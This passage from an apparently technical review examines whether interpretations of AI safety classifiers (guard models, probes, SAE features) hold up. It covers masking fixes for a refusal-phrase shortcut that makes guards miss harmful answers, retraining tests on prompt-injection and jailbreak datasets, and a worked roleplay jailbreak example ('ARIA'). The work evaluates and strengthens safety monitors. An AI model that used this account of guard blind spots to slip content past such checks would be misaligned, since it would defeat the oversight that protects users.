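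This looks promising as a repair. Feng and colleagues also infer that the same internal components partly mediate the shortcut at different positions, and that the shortcut is partly separable from the ability to recognise refusals. How well the experiment supports these inferences depends on whether the masks removed something specific to refusal phrases.

There is reason for doubt, because the guard's verdict was always "unharmful" in the examples for the discarded part. The examples for the kept part included none of the altered answers, except in the GuardReasoner set-up. Components that push the verdict towards "unharmful" on any text would therefore fit the examples for the discarded part well. Switching them off would make the guard more likely to flag any text, so refusal phrases would change fewer verdicts even if the guard's response to refusals stayed the same.

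The published F1 and recall figures make it possible to work out how many of the 1,406 harmless answers each guard flagged before and after masking:

| Guard model | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 190 → 203 | 29 → 47 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 181 → 218 | 79 → 168 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 176 → 218 | 37 → 90 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 229 → 232 | 69 → 72 |

After masking, both Llama Guard models became much more likely to flag answers, and their false alarms more than doubled. This did not show in F1 because the extra harmful answers they caught at least roughly offset the false alarms. Their failure rates with refusal phrases also fell to 0.35%, far below the 4–5% that the comparison sentences had caused before masking. If the masks had removed only the response to refusals, some failures like those from the comparison sentences should have remained.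 A general shift towards "harmful" therefore probably explains a good part of the improvement in Llama Guard.

A general shift toward flagging more content can't explain the result for Qwen3Guard 8B, where false alarms barely changed while failures fell from 6.03% to zero. For WildGuard, the shift was small compared with the drop in failures. The masks for these guards may well have removed something more specific. Lowering the original guard's threshold until it gave as many false alarms as the masked guard would show how much of the benefit comes from a general shift.

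Feng and colleagues didn't compare their masks with random ones of the same size either. They tried masking only heads, masking only neurons, and changing the penalty on the mask's size. These tests showed that the choice of components matters, but not how much a random deletion would have changed the failure rate. Random masks seem unlikely to have reduced failures so consistently. The missing comparison matters most for WildGuard, which lost 8.6% of its components.

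The neuron-only test also shows how a damaged guard can appear to be fixed. WildGuard's failure rate fell to zero, but the guard then caught only 30% of harmful answers, down from 67%. Only answers the guard would otherwise flag can count as failures, so a guard that misses more harmful answers has fewer chances to fail.

Even a mask that removed only the shortcut wouldn't show where the guard computes it. In the classifier with planted actors' names, switching off either the early MLP layer or the later attention heads would probably have weakened the shortcut. Jiang makes the same point about erasure, which tests whether a network can work without certain directions but doesn't locate the computation. Many other masks may also work. Feng and colleagues used a single random seed, and repeating the search with other seeds would show whether it selects the same heads and neurons.

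A more informative test would copy the selected components' outputs between two versions of an answer, one with the refusal phrase and one with a comparison sentence of the same length. If copying from the refusal version into the comparison version made the guard miss the harm, and copying the other way restored the correct verdict, that would be good evidence that these components carry the effect of the refusal. Tracing which earlier components change their outputs would then help to find where the guard recognises the phrase.

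## Does a reading survive a change of training data?

Feng and colleagues chose their masks in a single training run, and most of the weights and features that researchers interpret also come from one run on one set of texts. A developer who had collected slightly different texts might have built an equally accurate classifier with quite different weights. Retraining on different texts shows how much a reading depends on the particular texts in the training set.

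### Why equally good classifiers can have different weights

The entries of an activation are rarely exact copies of each other, but when they are near-copies, very different sets of weights fit the training data almost equally well. A small change in the data can therefore change which set fits best.

Suppose two entries both respond to violent vocabulary. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. In two training samples, their covariances with the label differ a little by chance, and w = Σ⁻¹Cov(x, y) gives these weights:

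| Training sample | Covariances with the label | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Second | (0.51, 0.49) | (1.25, −0.75) |

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides the shared part of the two covariances by 1 + 0.99 and the differing part by 1 − 0.99, so a chance deviation of 0.01 becomes 1. Someone who examined only the second classifier might conclude that its second entry is a sign of harmlessness.

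The two weight vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.24, but the classifiers' scores have a correlation of 0.96. The entries nearly always rise and fall together, so a weight on the difference between them hardly affects the score. The patterns, which are proportional to the covariances here, are almost identical. An L2 penalty makes the weights less unstable but doesn't remove the instability.

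### Retraining on random subsets

The easiest check is to divide the training texts at random into, say, five parts and train five classifiers, each leaving out a different part. The researcher then compares the classifiers' weight vectors, patterns and lists of top features, as well as their scores on a common set of texts. If the weights differ but the scores agree, the entries are probably redundant, as in the example.

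Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, ran this check on 150 linear probes, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models. Their study was about reasoning, not safety. They copied activations from a language model's step-by-step solution to a question into a run in which the model answered directly. The probes predicted which activations would lead to the correct answer.

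Each probe had five versions, and any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions. For each probe, the researchers found the least similar pair of versions. These are the medians:

| Model | Weights, least similar pair | Patterns, least similar pair | Weights compared with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

All the figures are cosine similarities. A cosine of 0.82 corresponds to an angle of 35°, and 0.99 to about 8°. The probes' weights changed noticeably, but their AUROC typically varied by only about 0.01 between the five parts of the data. Some of the change in weights may come from the L2 penalty, because the researchers chose its strength separately for each version.

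The same should apply to safety probes, since they use the same algebra and also have correlated inputs, but somebody needs to measure it. A cosine of 0.99 shows only that the pattern is stable when the new questions resemble the old ones. When Mehrafarin and Konstas tested the Llama probes on a different reasoning task, average AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.66.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Random subsets can't expose a cue that runs through an entire dataset, because every subset contains it. The alternative is to train on all the datasets except one and test on the one left out. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) does this for prompt classifiers, using 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will process,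 such as an email.

Six of the 18 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier can label these prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. For example, all of the roughly 10,000 prompts in Mosscap are attempts to extract a password, and all come with the same system message (standing instructions to the chatbot) about keeping the password secret. A classifier could label them all correctly by responding to that message, but it would then also flag an innocent question to the same chatbot. The datasets are also easy to recognise. A linear classifier using SAE features identified which one a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

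The main classifier was a logistic regression on the last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both the training and test data. AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of the training data in turn. For this test, he merged one very small dataset into Mosscap, leaving 17 datasets.

Six datasets had official test sets, so he could also compare accuracy on each:

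| Dataset | Accuracy with the same dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (prompt injections and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset (prompt injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
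| SafeGuard (attacks and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Without Enron in its training data, the classifier flagged about one in six ordinary business emails. When trained on the 16 other datasets without HarmBench, it caught only 43% of HarmBench. Wang and colleagues' probes, trained on far fewer sources, also missed most of HarmBench. Using a larger chatbot made little difference, as probes on Llama 3.1 70B averaged about 83% accuracy, compared with 82% for the 8B model.

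Part of the drop comes from the threshold. Fomin used 0.5 throughout, but the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the left-out datasets. The overall AUROC of 0.912 has a related weakness. It pools scores from 17 classifiers, and one classifier may give generally higher scores than another. But the classifiers also ranked some unfamiliar prompts badly. Within BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in emails, tables and code, AUROC was only about 0.65.

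Withholding datasets is practical for a probe, which takes little computation to train. For a guard model, it would mean fine-tuning a whole language model 17 times, and outsiders often don't have the training data. Fomin compared his probe with Llama Guard 3 and with Prompt Guard 2, a small encoder, but he used both only as released.

### What happened to the SAE coefficients

To see what the classifiers were using, Fomin trained another logistic regression on SAE features from layer 27 of the 8B model. He then retrained it without each of the 18 datasets and calculated how much of each feature's weight remained:

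retention = the smallest value of (weight without dataset i) / (weight with all datasets)

If a feature's weight is 4 with all the data, 3.8 without Enron, 0.4 without Mosscap, and close to 4 when any one of the other datasets is removed, its retention is 0.4/4 = 0.1. A negative retention means the weight changed sign.

Fomin calls 14 of the top 50 features (28%) shortcuts because their retention was below 0.5. Eight fired at fairly similar rates on malicious and harmless prompts. The other six fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, so they would have looked like good signs of an attack. One feature that separated the classes well kept only 3% of its weight without the jayavibhav dataset.

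The 28% figure depends heavily on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.3, 14% of the top features count as shortcuts, and with 0.7, 56% do. Other measures make the reading look more stable. Of the top 200 features, 179 kept the same sign in all 18 retrainings, and the rank correlation between the old and new weights averaged 0.89, with a low of 0.64 in the retraining without Mosscap.

A feature with low retention isn't necessarily a shortcut. Mosscap contains most of the password attacks, so a feature that responds to requests for a secret could lose most of its weight when Mosscap is left out of the training data. Asking for the secret is what makes those prompts attacks, but the classifier would have too few examples left to learn this. A correlated feature could also take over some of the weight. Because retention is a minimum, it doesn't reflect increases. A feature whose weight triples without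 one dataset and otherwise stays the same has a retention of about 1.

A shortcut that many datasets share can survive the removal of one of them. In three of the synthetic datasets used to train Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers, requests for academic formatting were associated with harmlessness. Training without one of the three would probably have left much of that feature's weight in place, so the feature would have looked like a genuine sign of harmlessness.

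Fomin also set the shortcut features to zero and repeated the test. Average AUROC on the datasets with both kinds of prompt fell from 0.867 to 0.866. AUROC rose by 2.8 points on deepset and fell by 2.4 on jayavibhav. He concludes that other features make up for the missing ones, and he doesn't claim that the shortcuts explain why performance drops on unfamiliar datasets. His conclusion is right, so we can't use the 28% to estimate how much of the drop a developer could fix by removing features.

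### A convincing explanation of one verdict

Fomin works through one prompt in detail. The user asks the chatbot to play ARIA, an AI from a universe where information is unrestricted, and then asks what ARIA would say about "synthesizing energetic materials". The classifier gives it a score of 0.896, above the threshold of 0.5. These are the features that contributed most:

| Feature, as named from its top examples | Weight | Activation | Contribution |
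|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic roleplay | 9.84 | 1.62 | 15.89 |
| Harmful AI responses | 17.55 | 0.77 | 13.44 |
| Non-English text or encodings | 1.77 | 6.09 | 10.79 |
| Jailbreaks with two modes | 4.04 | 1.00 | 4.05 |
| Chemicals and explosives | 3.22 | 0.98 | 3.16 |
| The next five features together | – | – | 12.34 |

The ten contributions listed in the explanation are all positive and add up to 59.7, but a score of 0.896 corresponds to a total of only ln(0.896/0.104) = 2.15 before the sigmoid. The bias and the unlisted features must therefore add up to about −57.5. The explanation is persuasive because the prompt does use roleplay to ask about explosives, but it leaves out the negative terms that cancel most of the listed contributions.

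The third feature is also odd, since the prompt is in plain English. Without its 10.79 points, the total would fall from 2.15 to −8.6 and the classifier would confidently label the prompt harmless. Each of the ten contributions is larger than the total, so removing any one of them would reverse the verdict if the others stayed the same. This includes the features named "garbled characters" and "multilingual", which contribute 2.27 each.

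These weights may come from a dataset of 1,034 multilingual jailbreaks that contains no harmless prompts. A classifier trained on it could easily learn to treat text in other languages as malicious. The feature with the largest weight, "harmful AI responses", could also get its 17.55 from one dataset. Fomin doesn't give the retention of any feature in this example, so we can't tell. The explanation would look just as convincing either way, because the product 17.55 × 0.77 doesn't depend on whether the weight would survive retraining.

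His solution is to multiply each contribution by the feature's retention. If "harmful AI responses" had a retention of 0.1, its contribution would shrink from 13.44 to 1.34 and it would drop out of the top ten. This method changed the list of the top 20 features for 98% of 1,000 prompts. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.27, compared with 0.99 for those that replaced them, but a gap like this is almost guaranteed because the formula includes retention.

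The new list helps show which signs of an attack are likely to be reliable elsewhere. It explains the verdict on the ARIA prompt less accurately, because the classifier added 13.44 to the score, not 1.34.

### Patterns can change between datasets too

Random subsets barely affected the reasoning probes' patterns, but a new dataset can change a pattern a lot. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) studied prompt classifiers on 13 datasets, nine of which contained malicious prompts. For each source of attacks, they calculated a direction, the difference between the average malicious and average harmless activation. On Gemma 4 12B, the average cosine similarity between two sources' directions was only 0.18.

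They then calculated the difference of means from all the sources but one and tested this direction on the source they had left out. It carried over well to the new attacks on Llama 3.1 8B (AUROC 0.93) and Qwen3.5 9B (0.96), but poorly on Gemma (0.74).

The fitted probes on Gemma did much better, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on datasets they were not trained on. This would make sense if their weights cancelled interference that the difference of means leaves in. A pattern such as the difference of means may vary less than the weights when the training data is resampled, but still detect less accurately.

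The results also depended on where the researchers took the activation. When they added a short text after the user's prompt and took the activation at the end of that text, AUROC for the difference of means on Gemma rose to about 0.93, even when the text was irrelevant. When the added text asked the model to classify the prompt, the cosine similarity between sources rose to 0.90. Gemma may therefore have a common representation of malicious prompts despite the low figure of 0.18, but one that isn't prominent at the last token of an ordinary prompt.

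The wording of the instruction had little effect on how well the fitted probes ranked prompts. On Llama, asking for the label "malicious" or "benign" raised AUROC by 3.8 points, and asking for a meaningless "A" or "B" raised it by 3.6. However, naming the real classes helped the probes catch more attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A direction can also move when the underlying model changes but the data stay the same. In Tsatsos's tests on successor models, the difference of means rotated by up to 35°, but the old probes still worked.

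### How strong does a false cue have to be?

Retraining on different data shows that a classifier learned a cue from one dataset, but not why it learned that cue instead of harmfulness. A 2026 forum post proposes that each property of a text has a "feature strength", and that when two properties predict the label equally well, a classifier will rely on the stronger one.

The experiments used general passages, not prompts or chatbot answers. In one, the training examples in one class were all code with Spanish text, and those in the other were all English prose. When the researchers tested the classifier on English code and Spanish prose, it sorted them by language. They repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 properties, using both probes and fully fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model.

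A single strength score for each property, like a chess rating, predicted most of the results. In pairs not used to calculate the scores, the higher-scoring property won 96.5% of the time with probes and 92.4% with fine-tuning. Language was among the strongest properties. The weakest included lying, sycophancy and whether a passage gave harmful advice. In a 27-billion-parameter model, harmfulness became more competitive, mainly with fine-tuning.

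For a probe, the likely reason is simple. Let p be the change in the average activation when a text goes from harmless to harmful, and q the change when the cue appears. If the two always occur together in training, the difference of means is w = p + q. Now compare a harmful text without the cue to a harmless text with it. Their activations differ by p − q, so their scores differ by

(p + q)·(p − q) = |p|² − |q|²

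If p has length 1 and q has length 2, the harmful text scores 3 points lower than the harmless one. The property that changes the activation more determines which text scores higher, and the size of that change may be unrelated to how much the property matters to a person.

The cue can put the harmful text below the harmless one even if it doesn't always match the label. Suppose p and q are perpendicular and the cue agrees with the label in 80% of the training texts. The difference of means is then p + 0.6q, and the harmful text still scores 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.4 relative to the harmless one. The harmful text scores higher only if the agreement is below 62.5%. A fitted probe can do better, because training penalises its mistakes on texts where the cue and the label disagree.

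In the forum post's experiments, adding exceptions to the training data helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. With a whole group of exceptions added, such as English code labelled as code, the classifier got the remaining combination right in 69% of cases. Most of the failures involved safety-related properties such as lying. Even a rare cue can do damage, as the actors' names planted in film reviews did.

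When two properties were about equally strong, fine-tuning again on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned. So a feature list from such a classifier could change even if the data stayed the same. The results are preliminary. An automated research system ran many of the experiments, and the author thinks at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong, but gives the overall story around an 80% chance of being correct.

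### The classifier in hand and the task

A weight that would change with different training data still describes the current classifier. Even if retraining would cut the weight of 17.55 to 2, the current classifier will multiply by 17.55 until someone replaces it. Users need that number to understand why it blocked a prompt, and developers need it to predict which harmless prompts it will block next.

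A claim about the task, such as "malicious prompts tend to use roleplay", needs more support. The feature should keep its weight when the developer leaves out each dataset in turn, and its pattern should look similar in datasets that different people built in different ways. Even then, all the datasets may share a shortcut, so the claim also needs a test on prompts edited to change the cue without changing the harm.

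Companies retrain their classifiers as new attacks appear, and a list of the previous version's top features may not describe the new one. Two versions can have almost the same accuracy and still block different harmless prompts. It therefore makes sense to keep the edited prompts from the first audit and run them again after each retraining, which takes much less work than interpreting the new weights from scratch.
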